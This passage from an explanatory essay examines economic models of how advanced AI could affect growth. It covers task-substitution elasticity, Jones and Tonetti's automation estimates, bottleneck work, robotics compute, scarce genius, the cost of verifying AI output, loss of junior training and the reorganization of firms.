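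Like the model behind the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, a task model treats production as a list of tasks, such as planting seed or checking an invoice, which firms give to people or machines. Output combines all the tasks as

Y = (α₁ × Y₁^r + α₂ × Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the quantities of each task, and the weights α reflect each task's importance. This is the CES formula again, with tasks in place of inputs. Within a task, a machine can fully replace a person, so σ applies only between tasks.

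Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on two tasks, σ is 0.5, and machines make one task 100 times cheaper relative to the other. Firms then use ten times as much of the cheaper task relative to the other. Since each unit costs a hundredth as much, spending on the cheaper task falls to a tenth of spending on the other, or from 50 to 9 percent of the total. Further improvement in the cheaper task then adds little to output, because about 91 percent of spending goes to the task that did not improve.

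Economists call this shift Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Farming and manufacturing have become far more productive, and their shares of GDP have fallen. Many services have improved slowly and take up a growing share.

A 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, uses the cost disease to explain why capital's share of income in the United States was fairly stable for most of the 20th century even though machines kept taking over work. In the chapter's model, capital's share rises when machines take over another task and falls as the things machines make get cheaper. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, these two effects eventually balance. In one example, capital's share levels off at about a third even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks.

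Growth is steady in that case too. With σ at 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year makes output grow by 2 percent a year in the long run. One percentage point comes from workers concentrating on fewer tasks, so each task gets more labor. The other comes from fewer scarce tasks holding output down. For other values of σ, growth equals the automation rate divided by (1 − σ).

In the model, if a unit of capital does as much of a task as a worker does, automating one more task raises output only when there is more capital per automated task than labor per remaining task. Otherwise, there is too little capital to take on another task. A shortage of capital can therefore slow automation itself, as well as limit what people produce alongside AI.

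### The gain from unlimited amounts of some tasks

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, later worked with Christopher Tonetti on how much an economy gains if some tasks become unlimited. The derivation in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*, takes only a few steps. Let s be the share of spending that goes to those tasks. In the formula above, s is also their fraction of the sum in brackets. As in the tenfold example, the term for anything unlimited shrinks to zero when σ is below 1. The sum then falls to (1 − s) times its old value. Raising that to the power 1/r gives

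new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of spending (s) | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33.3% | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| All labor, at a 60% share | 60% | 1.48 | 2.50 | 15.6 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer at σ = 0.5, because software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI takes over half of labor's two-thirds share of GDP. The gain is then 19 percent at σ = 0.3, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. Their March 2026 draft prints 18 percent at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19. A later essay by Jones also has 19, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at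 Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay.

These figures, like the smallest gains in the tenfold example, assume that all other inputs stay fixed. Suppose that capital, cognitive labor and other labor each earn a third of income, with σ at 0.3. The gain from unlimited cognitive labor then rises from 19 to 35 percent once capital has caught up, and to 169 percent if the displaced workers also move to other work. At σ = 0.5, the corresponding gains are 50, 100 and 300 percent. So 19 percent is a reasonable guide to the first year or two after the geniuses arrive, but much too low for the following decades.

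### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how quickly machines take over tasks. Official statistics cover output, labor, capital and the income each input earns, but nobody records which tasks firms have handed to machines. Jones and Tonetti therefore used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool built on a language model. For each industry, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates.

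By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year. Because the list contains only old tasks, the 81 percent does not mean that machines could replace four fifths of today's workers.

The next step is to separate the effect of better machines from other sources of growth. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labor's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. With σ at 0.3, automation at 1.7 percent a year contributes 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points, by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. That explains all of that growth, so none is left for people getting better at their tasks or for other gains in efficiency. TFP still grew by 1.2 percent a year, which must therefore have come from better machines. Because machines accounted for 35 percent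 of income, they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce that much TFP growth.

If firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while the machines kept improving at the old ones, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed list of tasks, and the other tasks would have held output back.

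This calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate need at least as much labor as the average task still left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If people are slow at a task and machines are good at it, firms will probably automate it early.

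The results are sensitive to both σ and the language model's answers. With σ at 0.1, the share of growth lost falls from 87 to 57 percent. With σ at 0.5, it exceeds 100 percent, meaning TFP would have declined. If the true automation rate was only half of what the language model reported, machines would have needed to improve only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the central finding nearly disappears. The measured rate would also be lower if the original list had split one hard-to-automate task into five. Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the exercise to see how much the answers vary.

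The estimates have also changed between drafts. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, which summarizes a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, reports that machines improved 5 percent a year faster than people and that automation explains around half of past growth. It's hard to put much weight on any one of these numbers, but Jones and Tonetti found that growth depended on machines taking over more and more tasks for every value of σ they tried.

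### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then used their historical estimates to simulate the coming decades. In the simulations, part of each year's output funds research, which improves machines so that they can take over more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research. Investment in capital stays at 20 percent of output, so there is no investment boom to speed up growth.

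One simulation assumes that machines across private business keep improving as they have since 1950. The other assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people was 9.5 points a year. Charles Jones presented a later version of the results in his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

| | March 2026 draft | May 2026 slides |
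|---|---|---|
| **Past pattern continues** | | |
| Growth in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Income per person in 2060, relative to steady 2% growth | +13% | +15% |
| **All machines improve like computers** | | |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

If the past pattern continues, AI has little noticeable effect on growth statistics within the lifetimes of people alive today. If all machines improve like computers, growth reaches the low end of Amodei's 10 to 20 percent around 2040 or a few years earlier. In the March draft, income even becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result only means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

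The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth at more than double its usual rate, and nothing like that has happened since. So it's better to read it as showing what would follow once machines everywhere began improving that fast, with the dates shifted to match.

The two simulations differ so much because they have different values of a number Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When total output rises by 1 percent, the extra research and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is below 1, each round of gains is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate, but if Φ is above 1, the gains get larger and growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 in the slower simulation and 2.06 in the faster one. Even in the slower simulation, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, but it takes a very long time to get close.

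Φ depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti approximate it from the data as

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth

Φ is about 1 if human improvement is 0.5 percent a year, automation is 1.7 percent, output growth is 3 percent and σ is 0.3. If σ is 0.5 instead, Φ is 1.3, so even the past pattern would eventually lead to an explosion. If σ is 0.2, Φ is about 0.9.

They also tried three assumptions about the last few tasks. Machines might take over every task by some date, never manage 3 percent of tasks, or keep reducing the human share without it ever reaching zero. If automation continues at its past pace, growth is practically the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. If machines improve at the rate computers have, the differences between the cases become important before 2060. If 3 percent of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent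 a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

### Evidence on how replaceable tasks are

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Economists have mostly estimated how easily capital replaces labor across a whole firm or economy. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues' analysis of many earlier studies, which argues for an average of 0.3, and recent estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower still, because firms can respond to higher wages by handing whole tasks to machines as well as by changing their mix of tasks, and these estimates include both responses.

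Their other evidence is the share of business income that goes to information technology. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are in almost every workplace. Yet the share rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price fell.

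This evidence has a weakness as a guide to AI. In a task model, computing's share of income falls when computers get cheaper at tasks they already do and rises when they take over new ones, so a falling share means the first effect has been larger. If AI workers begin to replace people in large numbers, the share should rise, which would be an early sign that the past pattern had ended.

Individual occupations also offer some support for weak links. In his slides, Jones cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Since then, the number of radiologists and their pay have both risen. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and making it cheaper can raise the value of the others. Jones expects the opposite for ride-hailing drivers, because a self-driving car takes over all of their work.

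None of this evidence settles what σ would be if cognitive work became 100 times cheaper and firms had 20 years to adapt. They could, for instance, redesign products to need less installation and repair. Epoch AI thought a value of 10 was more likely than 0.5 for substitution between remote and in-person work. A value of 10 seems too high given how little computers have displaced other spending, but the evidence is compatible with a long-run value well above 0.3. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from cognitive work from 19 percent to 238 percent, so uncertainty about σ affects the result as much as almost anything about AI itself.

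### Whether general AI breaks the pattern

US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electric power, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived during that time without changing the long-run rate. In an essay that shares its title with the slides, Jones accepts that automating intelligence may well speed up growth, but argues that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist similarly predicts modest effects on total growth for a decade or two.

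The steady 2 percent growth rate has more than one possible explanation. New technologies may not change growth much, or growth may have slowed without each new one, in which case AI could keep it at 2 percent for a while longer. Jones considers the second explanation pessimistic but possible. He guesses that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

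Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, inventors have strong financial incentives to work on whatever is scarce, so a million otherwise idle AI engineers might start developing plumbing robots.

Inventors have always had this incentive, though. Nursing and construction have been expensive for decades, and a machine that did either job would have made its inventor rich, so the historical automation rate already reflects efforts to automate scarce tasks. Coey's objection is strongest if automation was held back by having too few inventors, and weaker if progress on these tasks depends on slow physical testing, which more thinkers would speed up only partly.

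Coey also suggests modeling AI workers as a separate stock that companies build up at its own pace, instead of as part of a capital stock that grows slowly. A second suggestion is to let machines make people better at the scarce tasks, as when an electrician with an AI assistant finds a fault sooner. Jones and Tonetti rule out this kind of gain by assuming that a machine either replaces a person in a task or doesn't help with it at all. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

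*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's blog post about a talk by Jones, raises a different objection, about the automation rate. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before this transfer could have much effect. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation. According to the post, the later version of the model uses a σ of only 0.2. A lower σ on its own would slow growth, so other parts of the calibration must have changed too.

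The post attributes nearly the whole disagreement to timing. If machines can soon do the tasks that are now scarce, it hardly matters how scarce those tasks would otherwise have been. This is correct in theory. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

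By Jones and Tonetti's figures, people still did 19 percent of the tasks on the list in 2023. At the historical pace, that share takes about 40 years to halve. For it to fall to 1 percent by 2040, machines would have to take over the remaining tasks roughly ten times as fast as they have since 1950. A country of geniuses might achieve that for cognitive tasks within a few years. But Jones expects people to keep some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Fast progress in coding or mathematics is weak evidence of when machines will do these tasks.

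### Work that growth can do without

The last human tasks would matter less if the economy could grow without more of them. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must either expand or become infinitely valuable for output to grow without limit. As examples, he suggests producing food and energy, building shelter, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, making deliveries and keeping order. Output can keep growing while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, literature, hospitality, design and the work of academic economists.

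In Jones and Tonetti's formula, every task is a bottleneck, since holding the amount of any one task fixed eventually stops growth. Restrepo allows for both tasks that are bottlenecks and tasks that are not. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, including physical work done through machines, and that the supply of compute will grow without limit.

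From these he proves that AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work. If people kept one bottleneck task to themselves, AI would produce more and more of everything else while the output of that task stayed fixed, so the task's price would keep rising. Eventually the task would cost more than the compute needed to do it, and firms would switch to AI. People might keep some supplementary work, because it never becomes valuable enough to justify the compute.

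When every task is a bottleneck, output in the long run is simply

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A converts compute into output. People and machines no longer multiply each other's contributions, as they do in a Cobb-Douglas function. Output grows as fast as compute does. A worker earns what it would cost to replace them with AI, so wages don't fall to zero, but labor's share of income does, because Q keeps growing and H does not.

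The proof gives no dates, and it partly assumes that AI can do the last remaining tasks. The result fails if even one essential task needs a person no matter how much compute is available. Restrepo argues that for the most plausible candidates, such as therapy and medical care, enough compute could make up for the lack of human contact. Few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked empathy.

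In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure about activities whose value depends on a human doing them. Their example is professional sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement. But they don't think this threatens growth. For some production functions, an economy can grow forever by expanding only some of its tasks, while the rest stay fixed and keep a moderate price. AI would then need to be able to do only enough tasks to keep output growing.

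Their concern about materials is more serious. Restrepo's result requires that doubling labor and compute doubles output. If production also needs something that neither can make, such as rare earth minerals, that input would limit output once AI has taken over all the work. As people get richer, they also shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment. If they choose services that only people can provide, a growing share of spending would go to tasks that machines can't do.

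The comment also notes that being able to automate a task is not enough if a person remains cheaper. In one computer vision study it cites, people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades even if the cost of automating them halved every year. The prices of text-based AI have lately fallen much faster than that. But the cost of installing cameras and adapting a system to a particular bakery or workshop does not fall with the price of tokens, so physical workplaces may still automate more slowly.

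### Physical work and robots

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), Marc Bara of the ESADE business school adapts Restrepo's model to the case where physical tasks are much harder to automate. Restrepo already lets costs differ between tasks, although Bara presents this as a change to the model. Bara adds the possibility that some physical tasks cannot be automated at all, or that compute stops growing. In either case, people permanently keep a positive share of income.

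In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years, when labor's share of income falls from 100 to 50 percent, and physical work after 92 years, when it falls to zero. The calculation compares the world's compute with the amount needed to replace a fixed one billion working hours. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ calculations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹, or ten million times as many. The world's compute starts at 10²² calculations a year and grows by 22 percent a year.

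The dates depend almost entirely on these numbers. Bara enters 10²² calculations as a yearly total, but that figure is an estimate of how many the world's AI chips can do per second, so the yearly total should be about 32 million times higher. The billion hours equal the work of only 500,000 people, whereas the United States has about 160 million workers. AI compute has recently grown 3.3-fold a year.

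| Assumptions changed | Years until AI has the compute for all physical work |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Compute grows 3.3-fold a year | 15 |
| 10²² calculations per second | 6 |
| 10²² per second, and the whole US workforce | 35 |
| All of these | 6 |

The ten-million-fold gap between the calculations needed for physical and cognitive work is also doubtful. An AI worker using the medium-sized model from the data center calculations needs about 7 × 10¹⁶ calculations an hour, roughly 700 times Bara's figure for cognitive work. Bara's range for robots is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, so an hour of physical work takes between 50 and 50,000 times as many calculations as an hour of that AI worker's time, which is still a large gap.

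If the supply figure is a rate per second, the example would also imply that by 2025 the world had far more compute than it needed to automate all cognitive work. AI had not automated all cognitive work by then, so the amount of compute can't be what decides when it will. For physical work, what is missing is at least as likely to be the robot itself.

Specialized machines have long done physical work in predictable conditions. Combine harvesters thresh grain, and industrial robots weld and paint cars. Self-driving cars face much less predictable conditions, and they show how long it can take to finish automating a task. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles sponsored by DARPA, a US defense research agency. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but people still do most of the driving.

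As of 2026, no robot can do general manual labor as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects one around the end of the decade and estimates that Jones's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. The post argues that software is no longer the main obstacle. It says robots can now learn new movements about as flexibly as people do and mostly need more data and compute, so the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. As evidence, it cites two research projects on dexterity, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, the latter a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements.

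These projects are better evidence that robots can learn delicate tasks than that firms will soon find them worth using. A robot that folds a shirt correctly nine times out of ten is useless to a laundry if someone has to stand beside it, however impressive it is in a laboratory. The post gives no figures for what a general-purpose robot would cost or how often it would fail in an ordinary workplace. Those figures matter more for growth than the date of the first convincing demonstration, because firms would still have to buy tens of millions of robots before physical work stopped being scarce.

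## Human skills, management and the reorganization of firms

The tenfold example treats all cognitive work as interchangeable. In a real firm, some people do the tasks, while others choose the projects, check the results and decide when to change the methods. AI workers could add more than their working hours suggest if they replace the rarest kinds of human capital (people's skills, knowledge and experience), but they will add less if they still depend on human skills that few people have.

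### Rare talent as the bottleneck

The gain would be especially large if a lack of exceptional talent is already holding the economy back. Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2019), in *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*, built a model in which this is the case. They wanted to explain why wages and interest rates in rich countries had stagnated or fallen while computers improved so quickly. If capital and labor were the only inputs, better technology would have to raise the income of at least one of them. They therefore added a third input, "genius", which nobody can copy digitally and whose supply barely responds to its price. Output is

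Y = (a × T^r + b × G^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here T is what ordinary capital and labor produce together, G is genius, and a and b are weights. Genius then receives this share of income:

genius share = b × (Y/G)^((1 − σ)/σ)

When σ is below 1, genius's share of income rises whenever output grows faster than genius. Benzell and Brynjolfsson measured this share by adding up the pay of the top 3 percent of earners, some income of owner-managers, and corporate profits beyond a normal return on ordinary capital. In US non-financial corporations, this total rose from 6.7 percent of value added in 1984 to 31.4 percent in 2006. A σ of 0.33 fits the trend if the supply of genius stayed constant. At that value, the share grows with roughly the square of Y/G, so the entire increase requires output to only slightly more than double.

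The table starts from the 2006 share, with every quantity set to 1 and σ rounded to one third.

| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| Twice as much ordinary capital and labor | 1.44 |
| Ten times as much ordinary capital and labor | 1.77 |
| Twice as much genius | 1.14 |
| Unlimited genius | 1.21 |
| Unlimited genius, after capital adjusts | 1.54 |
| Twice as much of everything | 2.00 |

Without more genius, output stays below 1.8 times its starting level, however good ordinary machines become. Unlimited genius removes that ceiling and raises ordinary wages and the return to capital by 76 percent at once, which would attract a lot of investment. The fifth row assumes that capital earns 30 percent of the income that does not go to genius.

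*Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, applies the idea to Amodei's scenario. AI would turn scarce, expensive talent into something that costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy. This is probably the best economic argument for expecting more from geniuses than from the same number of ordinary workers. But the immediate gain is only 21 percent, because ordinary capital and labor become the scarce inputs. The wage gain also assumes that AI supplies genius and leaves ordinary cognitive work to people, which seems unlikely if it can do both.

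The genius share is hard to measure. Benzell and Brynjolfsson infer the normal return on capital from corporate bond yields. If investors required more than that, some of the "genius" income belongs to ordinary capital. The housing boom also contributed to the 2006 peak by making buildings look unusually cheap to own. The model does not quite explain low interest rates under their own estimates. In its simplest version, better ordinary technology lowers the return to capital only if the genius share exceeds σ, but the share peaked at 31.4 percent, slightly below the σ of 0.33.

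Some of the income attributed to genius may not come from talent. Benzell and Brynjolfsson also consider patents, well-organized firms and what they call "virtual real estate", such as ownership of the social network that everybody uses. A million AI geniuses could build a better social network and still not persuade anyone to switch. If half of the genius share comes from assets like these and they stay scarce, the immediate gain falls from 21 to 9 percent.

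### Where firms would use abundant genius

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, ask which questions a manager would give to AI geniuses. They place all questions on a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. A routine worker extrapolates from the known answer, which becomes less reliable with distance. A genius works out the exact answer, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. For a question at distance d, the values are

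routine worker: 1 − d/q, or nothing if d is greater than q

genius: 1 − η × d²

where q is the distance at which guessing becomes useless and η measures how costly new thinking is. When geniuses are scarce, the manager usually sends them just beyond the reach of routine workers, where nobody else can help and the cost is still moderate. Near the known answer a genius adds almost nothing.

AI geniuses are available in unlimited numbers but have a higher η than human ones. At first the manager leaves the routine workers where they are. AI takes the questions that used to go unanswered, and human geniuses move to the most distant ones, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Later the manager reassigns everything, and AI replaces routine workers completely unless its η is above 1/q².

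For example, suppose q is 0.25 and AI's η is 2, leaving out the few human geniuses. Routine workers alone produce a total value of 0.25. Using AI only on the unanswered questions raises this to 0.60, and letting it answer every question raises it to 0.83. In this example, firms get about 60 percent of the gain before they reassign anyone.

That may be too generous, because questions in the model arrive ready to answer. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on the paper, adds a "packaging cost", the cost of turning a messy need into a clear task, supplying the right data, and making the result safe to pay for. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80 percent of the problems it attempts, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If packaging costs $30, entrepreneurs keep preparing tasks until all available compute is busy, and compute earns $50 per attempt.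 If packaging costs $90, they stop preparing tasks, and AI workers sit idle once the existing tasks are finished.

How income is divided also depends on whether AI can finish a task alone. Garicano finds that if each task needs a human act, such as accepting legal responsibility, and compute is plentiful, all income goes to people. Wages also become more equal, because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has a brilliant free assistant. He says this need for a human act is why radiologists are still in demand. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology blogger, quotes a later essay in which Agrawal and Gans expect a "genius supply shock" and say society will probably adapt to it too slowly.

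### Checking the work

Verification may be the largest part of the packaging cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that growth will depend on people's capacity to check what AI has done, because intelligence will no longer be scarce. In their model,

effective labor = N^(1 − α) × (H + v × M)^α

N is human steering and checking, equal to hours times experience. H is human work on tasks with measurable results, M is the number of AI workers, and v is the share of AI work that people can afford to verify. Suppose firms add nine AI workers for each person doing measurable work, α is 0.5, and capital earns 40 percent of income. With capital fixed, output doubles if people can verify all the AI work. If they can verify only 30 percent of it, output rises by 48 percent.

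The formula in Catalini and colleagues doesn't imply a strict cap on the value of AI, although they describe verification as one. Since v is a share, more AI workers mean more verified work at any given v. With 99 AI workers per person instead of nine, output rises 2.8-fold even if v stays at 30 percent. Growth would stop only if v shrank about as fast as the number of AI workers grew.

Whether v shrinks depends on the cost of checking, which they write as

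cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience

AI workers will probably spread first through work with quick feedback, as they already have in programming, where it takes seconds to learn whether code runs. Their work is harder to check when feedback is slow, as in investing, where it may take years to learn whether a startup was a good bet. Checking also gets harder as firms give them longer projects. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into using unverified work anyway, which would raise measured output while hidden errors accumulate.

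*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much checking is worthwhile. OpenAI's GDPval, a test based on professionals' tasks, includes the time an expert needs to review each answer. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, review time alone limits the speedup to 3.6 times. When experts also redo the failed answers, the speedup falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

Better AI reduces the need for review, but only gradually. Let p be the chance that a draft contains an error. In Lijo's model, the best amount of checking is

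minutes of checking = t × ln(p/p*), where p* = t/(c − f)

Here t is the average time it takes to find an error, f is the time to fix it, and c is the time lost if nobody notices it. Below an error rate of p*, checking isn't worth the time. Suppose t is 5 minutes, f is 10 minutes and c is 10 hours. Then p* is about 0.85 percent. If one draft in ten is wrong, a sensible worker checks each for 12 minutes. If one in a hundred is wrong, the worker checks each for less than a minute. But if a missed error wastes 1,000 hours instead of 10, the worker should check each draft for 24 minutes even when only one in a hundred is wrong.

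The worker also has to know the error rate. To be 95 percent sure that it is below 0.85 percent, someone must check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. In the 1,000-hour case, someone must check about 36,000 drafts. This checking delays the use of AI in ordinary office work, perhaps by months, and can delay it for years where mistakes are very expensive.

Firms could let AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it reviews. Lijo found a different weakness in an AI reviewer that checked drafts against company filings. When given one-tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate.

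One software company has already made this switch on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers after the chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. By April 2026 it was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

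The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is some evidence that human checking does not put a hard limit on growth, though undone changes are a crude measure and some faults take years to appear. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, reports less encouraging data from a larger group of companies. The analytics company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers until May 2026 and found that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual productivity.

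### Skills that people learn in junior jobs

People who can check expert work usually learned how by doing simpler work. A junior lawyer who drafts routine contracts sees which clauses a senior partner changes, and gradually learns why. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't fully write it down. If AI takes over the routine work, there may be fewer experts in 20 years. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

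Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, estimates the effect on growth. In his model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Novices accept low pay in return for learning from the experts they work with, and they also have ideas of their own. Each novice ends up with the best skill they have seen or the best idea they have had, whichever is better. Automation lets experts manage with fewer novices, so fewer people learn from the best. The lasting loss in annual growth, in percentage points, is

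loss = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

where g is normal growth (2 percent), a is the share of entry-level tasks that firms automate, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65 percent), θ measures how much experts differ in skill (0.5), and T is the length of each career stage (20 years).

Automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent lowers it by 0.35 points. Ide combines the larger reduction with a forecast that AI will raise productivity by 7 percent in ten years. Once the slowdown fully sets in, it cancels a gain of that size in about 20 years. A century later, output is almost 20 percent lower than it would have been without the automation.

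A country of geniuses could automate much more than 30 percent. At 90 percent the same formula gives a loss of 1.2 points, more than half of normal growth. In the model, enough automation can stop growth, because hardly anyone learns from experts anymore.

Ide calls these figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they leave out new kinds of junior jobs and any inventions by AI. They also assume that progress depends on what human experts know. If AI workers have the same knowledge, output suffers much less when people lose it. AI assistants could also help experts who learned too little when they were young, although Ide finds that this may weaken the incentive to learn. The effect on growth over the next 15 years is small compared with Amodei's 10 to 20 percent. It matters more if the economy still needs people to check AI's work in the 2040s.

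Firms could replace some of the lost experience with deliberate practice. Catalini and colleagues suggest realistic simulations, in which a trainee might handle more unusual cases in a month than a junior employee used to see in a year. But somebody has to pay for this training, whereas novices used to cover the cost of theirs by doing useful work while they learned.

### Reorganizing the firm

Even a firm with skilled people and capable AI has to change how it works. Chatterji and colleagues picture a firm as a network of steps that turns inputs into a product. Speeding up one step often just creates a queue at the next, so the larger gains come from redesigning the network. The people who can redesign it have to leave their normal work for a while. New firms can start with a better design, which gives them an advantage over established competitors.

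This investment makes productivity gains show up late. Suppose a firm assigns 5 percent of its staff to redesigning its processes for two years, and output is 20 percent higher afterward than before the project. Statisticians do not count the new processes as output, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent at first and later rises by 26 percent from that lower level. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Weak productivity figures in a technology's first years are therefore poor evidence of whether it works, because useful and useless technologies can both produce them.

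The process can be slow even under good conditions. The software company put no limit on its developers' use of AI, and it still took ten months to double pull requests per developer. He and colleagues attribute a 46 percent rise to AI and much of the rest to company-wide trends. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12 percent, and the rest of AI's contribution was larger for people who used it more. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, too little to distinguish from chance. The same people used the same tools in both, so the existing system affects how much AI can add, though newer repositories also use more modern programming languages, which AI may simply handle better.

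The AI workers need an organization too. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence, meaning skill at tasks, from coordination, the ability to work well with others. Under their formula, a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, because the weaker skill holds the coder back. A writer with the opposite scores also gets 1.8, but as a team the two reach 5. An AI system that scores 3 at both skills would beat either person alone but lose to the team. AI can therefore surpass most individuals on tests long before it can replace a well-chosen team.

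Coordination determines how large a team can usefully become. With the numbers that Imas and colleagues chose for illustration,

best team size = 1.75/(1 − coordination) − 1

A coordination score of 0.75 gives a best team size of 6, and 0.95 gives 34. At 1 or above there is no limit, and one giant firm of AI workers could take over a large market. Greater competence makes each team more productive but doesn't change its best size. Until AI coordinates well, a million copies would work as many small teams, and people who can manage them would be valuable. In one scenario, human coordinators earn more than human specialists, although the coordinators are the weakest workers at the tasks themselves.

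Imas and colleagues cite evidence that AI teams were still poor at coordination. In tests from 2025, groups of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because they lost information when handing work over. In September 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. But copies of one model have the same knowledge and can pass on their complete working notes, so they could eventually coordinate better than people do. Such coordination could change the economy more suddenly than further progress on individual tasks.

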